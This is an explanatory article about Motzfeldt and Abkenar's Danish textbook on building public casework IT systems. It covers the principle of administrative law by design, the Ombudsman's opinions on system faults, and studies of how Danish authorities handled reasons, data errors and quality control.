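# Motzfeldt and Abkenar's Digital forvaltning: a Danish textbook on building casework systems

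## The book, its authors and the Danish law behind it

*Digital forvaltning: udvikling af sagsbehandlende løsninger* (roughly, "Digital administration: developing casework solutions") is a Danish law textbook by Hanne Marie Motzfeldt and Azad Taheri Abkenar. It covers the IT systems that public authorities use to handle individual cases, such as an application for a day-care place or a yearly tax assessment. These systems apply legal rules to people, sometimes without an official looking at the case, so a programming mistake can lead to an unlawful ruling. The book belongs to administrative law, the branch that governs how authorities must treat the people whose cases they handle.

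### The book and its authors

Djøf Forlag published the book in 2019. Hansen's *Udvikling af automatiserede sagsbehandlingssystemer og systemudviklingsmetoder* (2021), a Danish master's thesis on how authorities organise the building of automated casework systems, lists it as a first edition, first printing. *Offentlige myndigheder, digitalisering og god forvaltning* (Andersen and Røhl, 2021) gives the same title and year and the publisher's longer name, Jurist- og Økonomforbundets Forlag. Neither reference includes a page count, a chapter list or a description of the intended readers. This account relies on Motzfeldt's other writings and on works that cite the book, because none of the book's text was available.

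Motzfeldt had been writing articles on the same subject for several years before the book. In 2015 she wrote about the Parliamentary Ombudsman's demand that authorities design digital administration around legal values, and in 2016 about delegation in the development of IT systems. In 2017 she wrote about "administrative law by design", the principle that a public IT system must support compliance with the law. She was working at the University of Aarhus when she and a colleague from the University of Southern Denmark published a longer account in English, *Developing Administrative Law into Handling the Challenges of Digital Government in Denmark* (Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen, 2018). *Towards a Legislative Reform in Denmark?* (Motzfeldt, 2019), which appeared in December of the same year as the book, describes how Danish administrative law had developed while the public sector went digital.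 By 2020 she was associate professor of digital administration at the University of Copenhagen, and she held that post when she wrote *ForvaltIT*, a study with funding from the Ministry of Justice. The references give only Abkenar's name.

Few Danish legal works on digital administration existed when the book appeared in 2019. Denmark and Norway have similar administrative law because it developed in both countries under the Danish king, but Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen describe a sharp difference in how the two countries digitalised. In their account, Norwegian legal scholars researched the change extensively and influenced it, whereas Danish digitalisation went far ahead with little influence from legal scholars. Blume and Spies had already covered law and digital administration in *Ret og digital forvaltning* (2005), which has a similar title and the same publisher. Andersen and Røhl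 class the 2019 book as a general contribution to the literature rather than specialised work on discretion or machine learning. They list it separately from a 2020 textbook on development lawyers that Motzfeldt wrote with other co-authors.

### What a casework system does

Hansen defines casework solutions (*sagsbehandlende it-løsninger*, nearly the words of the book's subtitle) as systems that automate all or part of the application of the law. Electronic filing cabinets and word processors fall outside that definition. From the 1970s to the early 1990s, Danish authorities mostly used computers for these simpler purposes. Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen call this stage "electronic paper". Computers replaced the typewriter and the card index, but a case officer still had to initiate every action. Casework systems followed in the 1990s. They take over steps that officials used to perform,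 and many deal with citizens directly.

Motzfeldt and Abkenar use day care as a modest example. A parent who wants a place must apply through an online self-service system, which can fetch the family's income from an official database and work out what the parent has to pay, including statutory deductions and the sibling discount. A case officer is then supposed to review or adapt the result. Because of that last step, lawyers call this *decision support*, meaning that the software gathers information and calculates but a person is responsible for the outcome.

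A fully automated system opens the case, processes it, reaches the decision and sends it out, and where possible also carries it out. Danish taxation works this way on a large scale. Its systems collect information from employers and banks, calculate the tax and deduct it from people's salaries without a case officer. According to Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen, decision support spread through the 2000s, especially in taxation and environmental administration, and fully automated systems came into use alongside it in the 2010s.

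The line between full automation and drafting decisions for an officer to approve is less firm than it looks, because it depends on what the officer is *supposed* to do. If the officer approves every draft unread, the parent is in much the same position as under full automation. Both approaches also move the legal work earlier. A case officer who misapplies the sibling discount gets one family's bill wrong, but a programmer who misreads the rule gets the bill wrong every month for every family the rule covers, until somebody notices. As Hansen observes, the lawyer's task is now to find the legal answer for every possible case in advance, rather than for one citizen.

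### The law such a system has to follow

Danish administrative law consists of statutes and unwritten principles that supplement them. The central statute is the Public Administration Act (*forvaltningsloven*), which parliament passed in 1985, when officials still handled most cases by hand. Several of the rights in the Act apply to a "decision" (*afgørelse*), an authority's ruling in a case.

Section 8 of the Act gives citizens the right to be represented by someone else. For example, a parent in hospital may want her brother to apply for a day-care place for her child. If the only way to apply is through a web form that requires her personal digital login and has no function for a power of attorney, she cannot use that right. In *An emerging new sub-discipline within Danish Administrative Law*, Motzfeldt (2024) counts this among the most frequent legal problems in Danish digital administration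 and describes it as still unsolved.

The Act also requires authorities to give reasons for their decisions. A letter that states only what the parent must pay would hardly meet the purpose of that rule, because she couldn't tell which income figure or deduction had produced the sum. Section 7 requires authorities to guide people who need help with a matter. *Vejledningspligten og obligatorisk digital selvbetjening*, a Danish master's thesis on that duty, points out that section 7 took manual administration as its starting point, which leaves open how much guidance a web form must contain when no official is there to answer questions.

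Two of the unwritten principles matter a great deal for casework systems. The duty to investigate, also called the inquisitorial principle, requires the authority to make sure a case rests on sufficient and correct information. The authority can't assume that a figure is right just because it came from a public database. The principle of legality requires authorities to have a legal basis for what they do and to follow the rules that apply to them. If the day-care system calculates the discount by a rule that differs from the statute, the charge is unlawful, even if the system applies that rule consistently.

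Good administration (*god forvaltningsskik*) consists of norms of proper official conduct, which Motzfeldt describes as non-binding and as mainly the Ombudsman's work. One of them is that an authority should keep its affairs in order, with efficient and sound workflows. These norms can become binding, and Motzfeldt calls good administration an "incubator" for binding principles. Citizens' right to comment before an authority rules on their affairs began as such a norm, as did the authority's obligation to document the basis for its decisions. When the Ombudsman criticises an IT system, it therefore isn't always clear whether the authority broke the law or fell short of a standard that may become law later.

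All these rules apply equally whether an official or a computer does the work, unless a statute clearly provides otherwise. The authority remains responsible even when a private company has built the system.

### The Ombudsman

Denmark has no administrative courts. People can sue a public authority in the ordinary courts, but this is slow and expensive, and few people do it. The administration has its own appeal and supervisory bodies. The Parliamentary Ombudsman also reviews public authorities, either on his own initiative or in response to a complaint, which is free to file.

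As a result, most of the case law in this field comes from the Ombudsman. Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen cite the example of an influential Danish handbook on administrative law, which refers to more than 700 of the Ombudsman's opinions and fewer than 300 court rulings. The opinions are not strictly binding, but authorities generally follow them, and lawyers treat them as a source of law.

The Ombudsman can adapt old principles to new technology without waiting for parliament or a lawsuit, which is an advantage in a fast-changing field. But he mostly sees issues that come up in complaints or his own investigations, and coverage is uneven. Andersen and Røhl found that the courts, the Ombudsman and legislation all deal directly with giving reasons for decisions, but they found almost nothing in authoritative sources about how an authority should check a system's quality once it is running.

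### Why the question arose in Denmark

Denmark digitised early and centrally. Authorities share databases, and citizens use common systems for login, signature and official mail. In 2016 the United Nations ranked the country ninth in the world for e-government. Schou and Hjelholt (2019) trace the reforms from the early 1990s and describe how digitalisation began as an internal matter among ministries, agencies and municipalities and increasingly became a basic condition of citizens' contact with the state.

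Parliament then made much of that contact compulsory through four acts, one a year from 2012 to 2015, which required citizens to use digital self-service in one area after another. Gavina calls them the four omnibus acts in a master's thesis on the subject. A design flaw matters more legally when a web form is compulsory. People whom an optional form doesn't suit can write a letter or visit the office, but a missing function in a compulsory form can cut them off from a statutory right unless the authority keeps another channel open.

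Many authorities that once asked citizens for their income now retrieve the figure from a shared register. The national income register, eIncome, supplies data to systems at more than 150 other public bodies, which use it for purposes including tax and welfare benefits. Motzfeldt reports that authorities use flawed data from such registers in fully or partly automated decisions without first checking it systematically. One wrong entry can therefore lead to wrong decisions at several authorities, although each still has its own duty to investigate.

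Some authorities had also lost track of how their systems worked. Private companies develop most public IT in Denmark and usually run it afterwards. In 2015 the Minister for Taxation told parliament that suppliers held much of the knowledge about data and processes in the tax administration's more than 200 systems, and that the documentation was often poor. This made it harder for the administration to ensure that the systems complied with the law. Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen add that in the same year the National Police had to drop a tender for maintaining several key systems, because the systems were so badly documented that only the original supplier could have bid.

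The Ombudsman had been finding legal faults in public IT since at least the 1990s. A 1997 opinion concerned a system that broke the rules on documentation and filing by not storing the automated letters it sent to citizens. In 2005 he raised compliance more generally in a letter to the ministry responsible for science and technology, the Ministry of the Interior and Health, and the national association of municipalities. He wrote that he had observed compliance problems when authorities introduced IT systems, and asked them to deal with these problems as part of Denmark's upcoming municipal reform.

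Nine years later his successor wrote again, to the Ministry of Finance, whose Agency for Digital Government was in charge of the area. He also brought in the Ministry of Justice and parliament's finance and legal affairs committees. According to Motzfeldt's summary in *ForvaltIT*, he said that things had not improved. The two letters draw on what had reached the Ombudsman's office, so they don't measure how common the faults were. But they are fairly strong evidence that correcting systems one complaint at a time had not changed how authorities built the next ones.

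The Ministry of Justice responded in November 2015 with a short guide for authorities, *Notat om forvaltningsretlige krav til det offentliges it-løsninger* (2015). The ministry warned that legal requirements left out during development have proved expensive and difficult to fix later. It offered the guide as inspiration, did not claim that it was exhaustive, and referred readers to the Ombudsman's running list of requirements.

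In January 2018 the government and most of the parties in parliament agreed that new legislation must be "digital-ready". From 1 July that year, new laws had to make fully or partly digital administration possible, according to guidance from Digitaliseringsstyrelsen (2018), the Agency for Digital Government. Motzfeldt left the rules on hearing the citizen before a decision out of *ForvaltIT* because the agreement expressly mentioned them. By the time the book came out in 2019, parliament had therefore begun adapting legislation to digital systems, while Danish authorities were under instruction to make their systems comply with the law.

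## The legal case for building the rules into the system

Motzfeldt and Abkenar wrote on page 81 of *Digital forvaltning* that authorities must actively ensure that they design and use technology in ways that make lawful administration possible, contribute to it and promote good administration. This went further than requiring a finished public IT system to comply with the law, which few people disputed by 2019. They thought the duty seemed solidly supported by practice, administrative regulations and the assumptions behind legislation. The passage appears in the Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman's 2022 report on a tax system, *Udviklingen af it-systemet Deleøkonomisk Indberetningsløsning*. The duty is Motzfeldt's principle of administrative law by design (*forvaltningsret via design*). It applies before a system has handled its first case, so an authority could in theory breach it without having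 treated anyone unlawfully.

### Two premises

According to Motzfeldt, several leading Danish cases rest on the same two starting points. One is that administrative law applies equally to paper and digital work. The other is that each authority must organise its work so that it can comply with the law and the norms of good administration.

Neither premise is about software, but both affect how it must be designed, because a program can't add a missing step to a case as an official can. An official who notices that a citizen hasn't had a chance to comment can telephone her before deciding the case. A program contacts her only if somebody built in that step, and otherwise the step is missing from every case. An authority that wants to be able to obey the law therefore has to consider the law while it is still planning the system.

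The premises are hardly controversial. Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Overholdelse af forvaltningsretlige krav ved indførelse af nye offentlige IT-systemer* (2014) reprints correspondence from that year in which the Agency for Digital Government accepted both, and the Ministry of Finance endorsed the agency's reply. They can still be harsh in practice. In *Forvaltningsretlige krav til det offentliges IT-løsninger* (2018), an overview of his IT cases, the Ombudsman held authorities responsible even when they had bought a standard product, and even when no supplier sold one that could meet the legal requirements.

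Under these premises, the authority as a whole must comply with the rules, but it doesn't have to put every rule into code. It can sometimes comply by using a paper form or a member of staff. Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen, drawing on Motzfeldt's 2017 article, therefore define administrative law by design to include working practices and organisation as well as technology. In their account, it lasts until the authority replaces the system.

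### Search fields and powers of attorney

Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen trace the principle to two cases about finding old files. In 2003 the Ombudsman asked the police for certain cases about unpaid fines, but their records system could not identify them. A few years later, in a case published as FOB 2006.390, he examined the system the University of Copenhagen used to file cases about state student grants. Staff could search only by a student's personal identification number, so they could not look up earlier cases on a particular topic or provision.

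Authorities must treat like cases alike, so an official who applies a grant rule needs to find the university's earlier decisions under it. The Ombudsman doubted that the university could keep its practice uniform if officials couldn't search for those decisions. His criticism concerned the system's design and didn't depend on finding two students whom the university had treated differently.

The right to a representative has caused more trouble. In 2012 the Ombudsman looked at two self-service systems, one for student grants and one for young people's travel discounts, neither of which let anyone act for the applicant (FOB 2012-5). He concluded that applicants who wanted a representative must be able to apply and receive the decision on paper, and that the authorities had to tell them so clearly. He returned to the matter in 2016 (FOB 2016-1) after finding that the paper alternative had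 not worked. According to his overview, representation in travel-discount cases became possible only in March 2015, when a shared digital power of attorney came into use. For student grants, he did not have enough information to conclude that the authorities had clarified the matter properly until the autumn of 2015. A paper alternative was legally good enough, but applicants could not use it for several years, which is a good practical argument for dealing with section 8 at the design stage.

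### The duties and their dates

The Ombudsman set out most of the specific duties in a case about EFI, the tax authorities' shared debt-collection system. He first asked in May 2005 how the Ministry of Taxation would make the planned system comply with administrative law. He did not receive an adequate description for almost nine years, and by then the system was partly in use. In an August 2014 opinion, he criticised the delay and listed general preconditions for developing public IT soundly (Folketingets Ombudsmand, 2014).

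Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen call the opinion a turning point. They write that EFI violated debt-collection law, data protection law and citizens' right to be heard. The Ombudsman was more reserved and left the question of whether EFI adequately supported the rules to later individual cases. The authorities eventually shut the system down because of its errors.

| Duty | When the Ombudsman stated it | Relation to the 2019 book |
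|---|---|---|
| Map the case types and the steps in each | August 2014 | Before |
| Map the rules that apply to them | August 2014 | Before |
| Design the system to fit those rules | August 2014, building on the earlier search cases | Before |
| Have lawyers available in every major phase | August 2014 | Before |
| Map connected systems and settle who is responsible for what | June 2022 | After |
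| Carry out sufficient tests before launch | 2022 or 2023 | After |
| Monitor the system in use | 2022 or 2023 | After |

The last two rows are uncertain because Motzfeldt's 2024 article dates both duties to 2022 but cites opinions numbered 2023 in a footnote. The article also gives 2024 as the starting year for the duty to involve lawyers, evidently a misprint for 2014.

*Legal mapping* covers the first two duties. The authority lists the types of case the system will handle and the steps each can go through. It then works out which procedural and substantive rules apply, such as the duty to give reasons and how to calculate a payment. For day care, the list would include ordinary applications, applications by a representative and disputes over the registered income. The Ombudsman also expects authorities to consider whether to seek a change in the law to make it better suited to automation.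 Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen call the whole exercise a "good administration impact assessment".

The authority then has to decide very carefully how the system will follow the mapped rules in every course a case might take. Lawyers must be available when the authority specifies, designs and tests the system.

Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen draw a separate reason for mapping from the Danish doctrine of delegation. An authority may hire a company for practical tasks, but needs a statute to hand over the power to decide. A company may look after elderly people, for example, but may not determine who qualifies for care. If the rule on sibling discounts is unclear and a supplier's programmer picks one reading, that choice settles what many families pay. Motzfeldt and Næsborg-Andersen argue that programming is a technical task, and not an unlawful transfer of power, if the authority has worked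 out and approved the detailed interpretation itself, has lawyers at hand throughout, and keeps real insight into and control over the finished system.

Motzfeldt and Abkenar built this argument by analogy from a 2017 case about NemID, the national digital login, which a private company issued. The case concerned access to public services, not a casework system, and the Ombudsman took no further action once the Ministry of Finance had begun work on legislation. The reasoning seems sound, but the case gives it only weak legal support.

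The 2014 list already included testing among the phases that needed lawyers. DKNYT's *It-fejl hos Skat betød manglende renteopkrævninger i to år* reports that a tax account system launched in 2013 failed to charge thousands of companies interest for more than two years. Jørgen Steen Sørensen, then the Ombudsman, called it extremely unfortunate that a central system with such large defects had gone into use at all. A separate duty to test sufficiently came later.

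Monitoring had the weakest legal basis when the book appeared. Two years later, Andersen and Røhl still had to derive a duty of ongoing quality control from general principles such as legality and proportionality. They reasoned that an authority should check more thoroughly when decisions intrude heavily on people's lives, the system handles many cases, or the outcome depends largely on the technology.

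### When one system feeds another

The 2022 report concerned a system that rental platforms use to report what people earn from renting out homes, cars and boats. People who rent these out get a larger tax allowance if a third party reports the income. The system went live in early 2021 and sends the figures to the national income register, where tax and benefit authorities get them for their own decisions.

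The agency that built the system had listed its administrative-law requirements and recorded how the system should deal with each. It noted that the duties to hear the citizen and to give reasons were not relevant, because the system made no decisions.

The Ombudsman did not accept that reason by itself. For instance, two platforms might report conflicting figures for the same landlord, and somebody would have to ask her which was right. Nobody will ask her if the reporting system ignores the conflict and the benefits office assumes that the figure is settled. An authority must therefore work out where in the whole chain of systems each requirement will be met and who is responsible. This adds considerably to the mapping that the 2014 opinion called for.

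The same project provides some evidence for involving lawyers early. Late in development, the team found that the tax authorities lacked the information to divide the allowance correctly among certain landlords. Parliament amended the law in November 2021. In its own evaluation, the agency concluded that the problem should have been found much sooner and recommended involving lawyers from the tax authority in daily development work.

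The agency had also launched the system knowing that landlords and platforms could not use a representative. Its notes show that the team had left the function out of the first version, although the tax authority's lawyers expected it to be included. The Ombudsman called this very regrettable. The agency knew about the right to use a representative, because mapping had identified it, but still gave it low priority.

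He did not test the system, and said he had no basis for concluding that anyone had suffered a concrete problem. His report is mostly about the division of responsibility between authorities. Motzfeldt reads it as a reaction to the lack of control over data from companies such as Airbnb, which is a fair reading of where its argument leads.

### A rejected application, step by step

Suppose a parent applies for day care online but leaves a mandatory field about her other children blank, and the system rejects the application. The authority's duties depend first on whether the rejection is a "decision" under the Public Administration Act.

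A working group of officials under the Ministry of Justice considered this kind of case in the sixth draft of a report, dated April 2020, which Andersen and Røhl summarise. The group concluded that rejecting an application because a mandatory field is blank or wrongly filled in is a decision, but that a request for more information while the applicant is filling in the form normally is not. It also acknowledged a range of cases in between that are hard to classify. The draft is not a binding interpretation, but the distinction is sensible.

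It also means that a small programming choice can change the parent's legal position. If the form accepts her application and then rejects it, she has received a decision, but if it only highlights the blank field and waits, she probably hasn't. Andersen and Røhl point out that the first people to face such questions are often IT specialists without particular expertise in administrative law, who may not notice the legal question.

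If the rejection is a decision, section 22 of the Act requires written reasons, because the parent did not get what she asked for. Under section 24 the authority must cite the exact rule it relied on and, where necessary, the important facts, so an error code is not enough. The reasons can be short. When an applicant fails to meet a necessary condition, the authority can generally point to that without discussing how it would have assessed the rest of the application. But the programmer needs a rule to cite, and may discover while looking for one that the law never required the information.

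If there was no decision, the Act does not require reasons, but good administration may. Andersen and Røhl cite page 199 of the book and an older legal commentary for the norm that authorities should tell people about the more important steps in their case and explain them. A prompt that the parent can answer in ten seconds is hardly an important step. It seems more important if she doesn't have the information and the form won't let her continue, because her application then ends there. If the form explains what is missing, why it matters and how to get help, the authority has largely met its obligation to explain, whether or not there was a decision.

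The earlier duties apply fairly easily to this example. Mapping should identify the incomplete application as one course a case can take. A lawyer should classify the rejection before anyone programs it, testers should submit incomplete forms, and the authority should later check whether many applicants get stuck at the same field.

Something similar happened in 2010. Several hundred qualified applicants were turned down for higher education because their exam certificates had not arrived with their online applications. The Ombudsman asked whether the admissions system was at fault, and whether applicants had received a receipt showing if the certificate was attached. He closed the case after the ministry offered all of them places and improved its guidance, and his overview does not give the cause of the missing certificates.

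### How far the duties bind

Much of the law in these examples is statutory. A parent who cannot use a representative has lost a right under section 8, whatever the legal status of administrative law by design. It is harder to say whether the duties about process are binding. An authority might skip the mapping, consult no lawyers and still happen to launch a system that complies with every rule. It is not obvious that the authority would have broken any binding law.

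The Ombudsman can criticise such an authority, but his opinions are not strictly binding, and his criticism may rest on good administration alone. In the rental case, he asked the agency to report back by 1 November 2022. His wording was milder than some accounts suggest. He wrote that authorities *could* settle their roles through dialogue, among other means, while Motzfeldt writes that the responsible body *has to* start a dialogue with those in charge of connected systems.

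Motzfeldt argues that these norms are becoming binding, as others did before them. Citing her 2019 article, she says that norms of good administration developed in the 1970s through an exchange between supervisory bodies and legal scholars, and that parliament later wrote some of them into statutes. She adds that heads of authorities already have binding, though unclear, duties to supervise their organisations and ensure proper workflows. The design duties apply these responsibilities to software. By 2024 she thought the pattern in the cases had developed into binding principles or was close to doing so. This is more cautious than her 2018 account with Næsborg-Andersen, which described mapping as an outright requirement since 2014.

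The later and more cautious position seems right. Since 2013, the Freedom of Information Act has required authorities to promote openness when they choose and develop IT systems. Motzfeldt treats this duty as codifying what the Ombudsman had already developed. A sceptic could reply that parliament can clearly enact a design duty, but has done so only for openness. Central government has otherwise mostly relied on guidance, including a chapter on administrative-law requirements in Finansministeriet's *Vejledning om digitaliseringsklar lovgivning* (2015), which the official legal database now marks as historical.

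The Ombudsman's quotation from page 81 adds less authority than it might appear to, because the book based the principle partly on practice, most of which came from the Ombudsman himself. He then cited the book in support of the same principle. Motzfeldt acknowledges this circularity and sees it as the normal way Danish administrative law develops. The quotation shows that the Ombudsman agrees with the book, but it is less clear how a court would rule.

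Even duties that authorities accept may not be enough to protect citizens' basic rights. Denmark's national human rights institution, Institut for Menneskerettigheder, has found that authorities pay too little attention to these rights when they develop digital systems, and it wants the government and parliament to tighten the requirements.

### The comparison with EU law

EU law already imposes some comparable duties in binding form. Under Article 24 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that handles personal data must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it does so lawfully. In Motzfeldt's account, the organisation first analyses the risk of unlawful processing, then chooses measures to deal with it and continues to supervise the processing. She finds the resemblance to the Danish duties striking, and sees the same approach in newer EU rules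 on cybersecurity and artificial intelligence.

She found no recent legal source that applied the EU rules by analogy in Danish administrative law, but thinks the rules may have influenced that law without acknowledgement. This explanation fits only some of the dates. The Ombudsman criticised the university's file system ten years before the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016. The EFI opinion also came before the adoption, but after the European Commission had proposed the regulation. EU influence is more plausible for the later duties to test and monitor.

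The EU's AI Act will add binding duties for high-risk systems, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include assessing whether people qualify for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Act generally does not cover conventional programs that only carry out rules written by people. A day-care system that calculates the sibling discount from a fixed formula would therefore fall outside it, and the authority's duties would still come from the GDPR and Danish administrative law.

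## What studies of Danish authorities found

Three studies from 2020 and 2021 give some idea of how Danish authorities handled these duties. Motzfeldt collected complaint files for *ForvaltIT*, Andersen and Røhl interviewed people who run casework systems or make decisions about them, and Hansen read the tender documents for EFI, the failed debt-collection system. The studies can show whether authorities had the problems Motzfeldt and Abkenar wanted to prevent. They give only indirect evidence on whether the book's remedy, early legal work, prevents those problems, because none compared systems built with it to systems built without it.

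### Complaints that authorities could not find

Motzfeldt planned to ask central government bodies for their recent cases about IT systems, sort the cases by legal problem, and see whether they showed the same general difficulties as the Ombudsman's opinions. But most of the bodies she approached had great difficulty finding the cases.

This was mainly because authorities file a complaint under its subject, such as student grants, so they can't search for complaints in which the software was at fault. In several cases, the private companies that ran the systems also ran the helpdesks that took citizens' questions and complaints, and the authorities did not always have access to the helpdesks' records.

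Some authorities made an extra effort to help. Case officers supplied files that they or their colleagues remembered, and other bodies offered general material or interviews with managers. Motzfeldt then turned to the municipal citizens' advisers (*borgerrådgivere*), who help people unhappy with how their municipality treated them. The advisers couldn't search for such cases electronically either, and most declined her request. Those who took part went through their files by hand or relied on memory.

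This is a weak sample. People tend to remember unusual or exasperating cases, and the advisers mostly hear from people with a grievance. Motzfeldt assumes that the files are reasonably representative, but she could not check this. She acknowledges that the result may look worse than the average citizen's experience, because she wasn't looking for systems that worked well. She had also just co-written the book, so she was not disinterested. The files are good evidence that certain faults occurred, but not of how often they did.

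The failed search is better evidence than the files because it doesn't depend on which cases people remembered. Motzfeldt links the search to a 2010 opinion in which the Ombudsman criticised a municipality for not looking into a citizen's complaint about insoles from a private supplier. The municipality had a duty to supervise the supplier and to react to signs of problems. She argues that authorities have the same duty to supervise IT suppliers, and can hardly fulfil it without knowing at least how many people have complained about a system.

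She considers this the most serious problem in the study. If nobody collects the complaints, unlawful administration can continue for years, and authorities may repeat the same mistakes in the next system. The finding applies only to central government, since she did not have enough data to judge municipalities and regions. The problem closely resembles the fault that the Ombudsman criticised in the University of Copenhagen's file system.

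### Wrong data and missing functions

Several of the files concern authorities that trusted a computer record over the citizen. Copenhagen stopped a woman's sickness benefit because its system showed that she had reported herself well. She objected repeatedly and had a doctor's statement, but the municipality did not check the entry until the citizens' adviser became involved. The entry was wrong, and she received the money she lived on almost a year after her first objection. The municipality first described the error as a one-off, then concluded that the data exchange between its system and a labour market portal had a more systematic fault.

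Sorø municipality told a man to repay cash benefits because its system showed income from a job. He said he hadn't had a job, but the municipality stood by its decision and referred him to the record, which a later check showed to be false.

Better software might have caught these errors, or an official who took the objection seriously might have. Motzfeldt recommends clear rules for registering data and manual checks, and sees little reason to change the law because the duty to investigate is already clear. These cases support administrative law by design in its broad form, which includes working practices, but they are weaker evidence for the narrower claim that lawyers need to shape the software before anyone programs it.

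A case from Høje Taastrup supports that claim better. A blood clot had left a man with serious lasting injuries, and his daughter was his legal guardian. She could not apply for housing benefit or a heating supplement for him because the online forms had no function for it. Udbetaling Danmark, the national benefits agency, advised using the father's personal digital login, which the citizens' adviser noted was unlawful. The municipality's service centre then accepted a paper application but wanted the father's signature, despite the guardianship. After further pressure from the adviser, somebody found a paper form that the daughter could sign. A list of likely applicants would probably have revealed the problem before three offices spent time on it.

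Other people got stuck because nobody had planned for their situation. When some applicants for Danish citizenship answered that they had no children, the form blocked them from continuing or required documents about the children they didn't have. The ministry's support staff advised some of them to upload a blank file. A man living in Germany needed a Danish digital login to register for an assessment before he could study in Denmark. The login required a Danish personal identification number, which he couldn't get until he had started the course.

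The files also contain many complaints about poor guidance. Authorities often failed to tell people that they could apply on paper, and some insisted on digital contact without a legal basis. Copenhagen's parking centre, for example, accepted only digital requests for access to documents until the citizens' adviser pointed out that this restriction required a statute.

### How the reasons in a letter go wrong

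Some authorities failed to give proper reasons because they hadn't noticed that their system was making decisions. For example, students who applied too early for a state grant got a short pop-up message turning them down. The Ombudsman regarded the message as a decision that required reasons and information about how to appeal, but the ministry disagreed.

An online appeals portal had a similar fault. It automatically dismissed appeals when the fee had not been paid, without adequately explaining why. An employee at Nævnenes Hus, the body that houses many of Denmark's appeals boards, told Motzfeldt that the authorities had not been fully aware that these dismissals were decisions. Developing a new system took fewer resources than correcting the existing one would have. This is probably the best example in *ForvaltIT* of why legal questions should come early, although it rests on one employee's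 account.

Other authorities knew that they had to give reasons but didn't understand their own system well enough to do so. Two people in Rebild complained that they couldn't see how the municipality had calculated a wage subsidy. When they asked for the calculation, they got a simplified version. Solving the problem properly required contacting the IT supplier.

The National Social Appeals Board (*Ankestyrelsen*) has larger-scale figures from complaints about Udbetaling Danmark. It found that the agency had given inadequate reasons in 63% of the housing benefit cases it considered on their merits in 2017, and in 57% in 2018. Across all types of benefit, it upheld 81% of the agency's decisions in 2018. These figures cover different groups of cases, but they suggest that people often got the right result with a poor explanation. They include only decisions that people complained about, so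 the rate of inadequate reasons among all the agency's decisions could be quite different.

The interviews by Andersen and Røhl help explain how such letters come about. Between July 2018 and April 2019, one of the two researchers interviewed 43 people working in areas such as tax, pensions, employment and policing. They included middle managers responsible for casework systems, consultants who assisted them, senior managers and policy advisers. The interviews were open, and most people brought up the legal requirements they found relevant without prompting. The researchers identified 143 topics, grouped them into 29 themes, and wrote about two of these in the article. More than half of the interviewees brought up the giving of reasons.

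At several authorities, a few key employees maintain a spreadsheet or database of short standard texts, which can contain several hundred entries. Each text supplies part of an explanation, such as the legal provision that applied or a consideration that affected the result. The software selects texts based on the case data and the applicant's and case officer's choices, then merges them into one statement of reasons.

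Combining standard texts allows for much more specific letters than a single text would, but it makes the texts harder to maintain. Suppose a day-care letter combines a text about the sibling discount with a text about the final charge, which refers back to the discount. If Parliament changes the discount and an employee updates the first text but forgets the reference in the second, parents receive a letter that cites both the new rule and the old one. Some interviewees also said that a letter can be hard to understand even when every text in it is correct. The key employees themselves can lose track of the combinations over time.

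Legal mapping before launch would help an authority write the right texts, but it wouldn't prevent an error that somebody introduces three years later. The merged letters are therefore a better argument for checking systems in use than for early legal work.

The interviews also showed that authorities sometimes believed the law was stricter than it is. A few people thought the full reasons had to appear in the decision letter itself, although the law allows the letter to refer precisely to another document. Authorities mostly avoided illustrations and other ways of making reasons clearer. Andersen and Røhl suggest layered reasons, with a short explanation that most people can follow and easy access to the detailed rules. These misunderstandings are a good reason to have lawyers on a project, since they can tell developers what the law permits as well as help prevent breaches.

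Some of the caution was sensible. Several practitioners said their authorities had decided against more advanced machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, because the technique makes it harder to connect a result to a legal rule. One preferred decision trees, which reach a result through a series of explicit choices that the authority can document and explain.

### Checking systems after launch

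Almost everyone Andersen and Røhl interviewed took it for granted that an authority must update its system when the law changes. Only a minority said anything more about ongoing quality control, and they mostly talked about technical matters, such as whether a website was available.

There were exceptions, mainly at authorities with more advanced technology. One authority based its partly automated decisions on a statistical model whose results it could trace to rules and data. It also ran a machine-learning model internally as a demanding benchmark for the first model's accuracy. This way it got some of the benefit of machine learning without having to explain a machine-learning decision to a citizen. Another authority planned to improve its model at least every other year. A third had tried to stop employees from trusting the software's suggestions too readily (automation bias).

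Nobody described documenting these checks systematically or mentioned publishing the results. Several people expected auditors to do some kind of control, but they rarely knew what it would involve. Andersen and Røhl think the most likely explanation is that few authorities did systematic checks at all.

That seems plausible, but the interviews can't establish it. The researchers didn't observe the work or examine the systems, and a manager may not mention a routine check in a conversation about good administration. They found interviewees through *snowball sampling*, in which each person suggests others, so the group may share contacts and opinions. KOMBIT, a company owned by the national association of municipalities, funded part of the research, although the researchers saw no conflict of interest. If anything, one would expect this funding to favour a kinder picture of municipal practice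 than the one they gave.

Their conclusion has some outside support. Andersen and Røhl cite a 2020 report by Sweden's National Audit Office on automated decisions at three state authorities. The auditors found that the authorities tested whether information flowed correctly through their systems, but had shortcomings in how they checked that the decisions were right. In Denmark, a 2019 scandal over faulty telephone data that the police had supplied as evidence in criminal cases showed how errors can arise and grow after a system goes into use.

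The interviews ended in April 2019, the year the book came out, so they can't show its effect, but they are relevant to how its argument might work in practice. The officials knew the explicit rule on giving reasons, but the general principles behind it had little influence on them. For quality control, which had almost no explicit rules, they relied on professional IT standards and didn't see it as a legal matter. If this is typical, a broad principle such as administrative law by design will probably change little until the Ombudsman or parliament turns it into specific duties, as the Ombudsman has since done for testing and monitoring.

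Andersen and Røhl warn that officials given specific duties may follow the wording and overlook the purpose, as some did with the rule on giving reasons.

### EFI and the risk of deciding too early

The main practical objection to settling legal requirements early is that developers rarely know at the start everything a system will need. Hansen examines this problem by comparing two ways of building software. In *plan-driven* development, the customer and supplier write down all the requirements, and the supplier then designs, programs and tests the system in that order. The customer gets working software only at the end. In *agile* development, a small team that includes the customer builds one working part at a time in short cycles, and tries what it has built before deciding what to do next.

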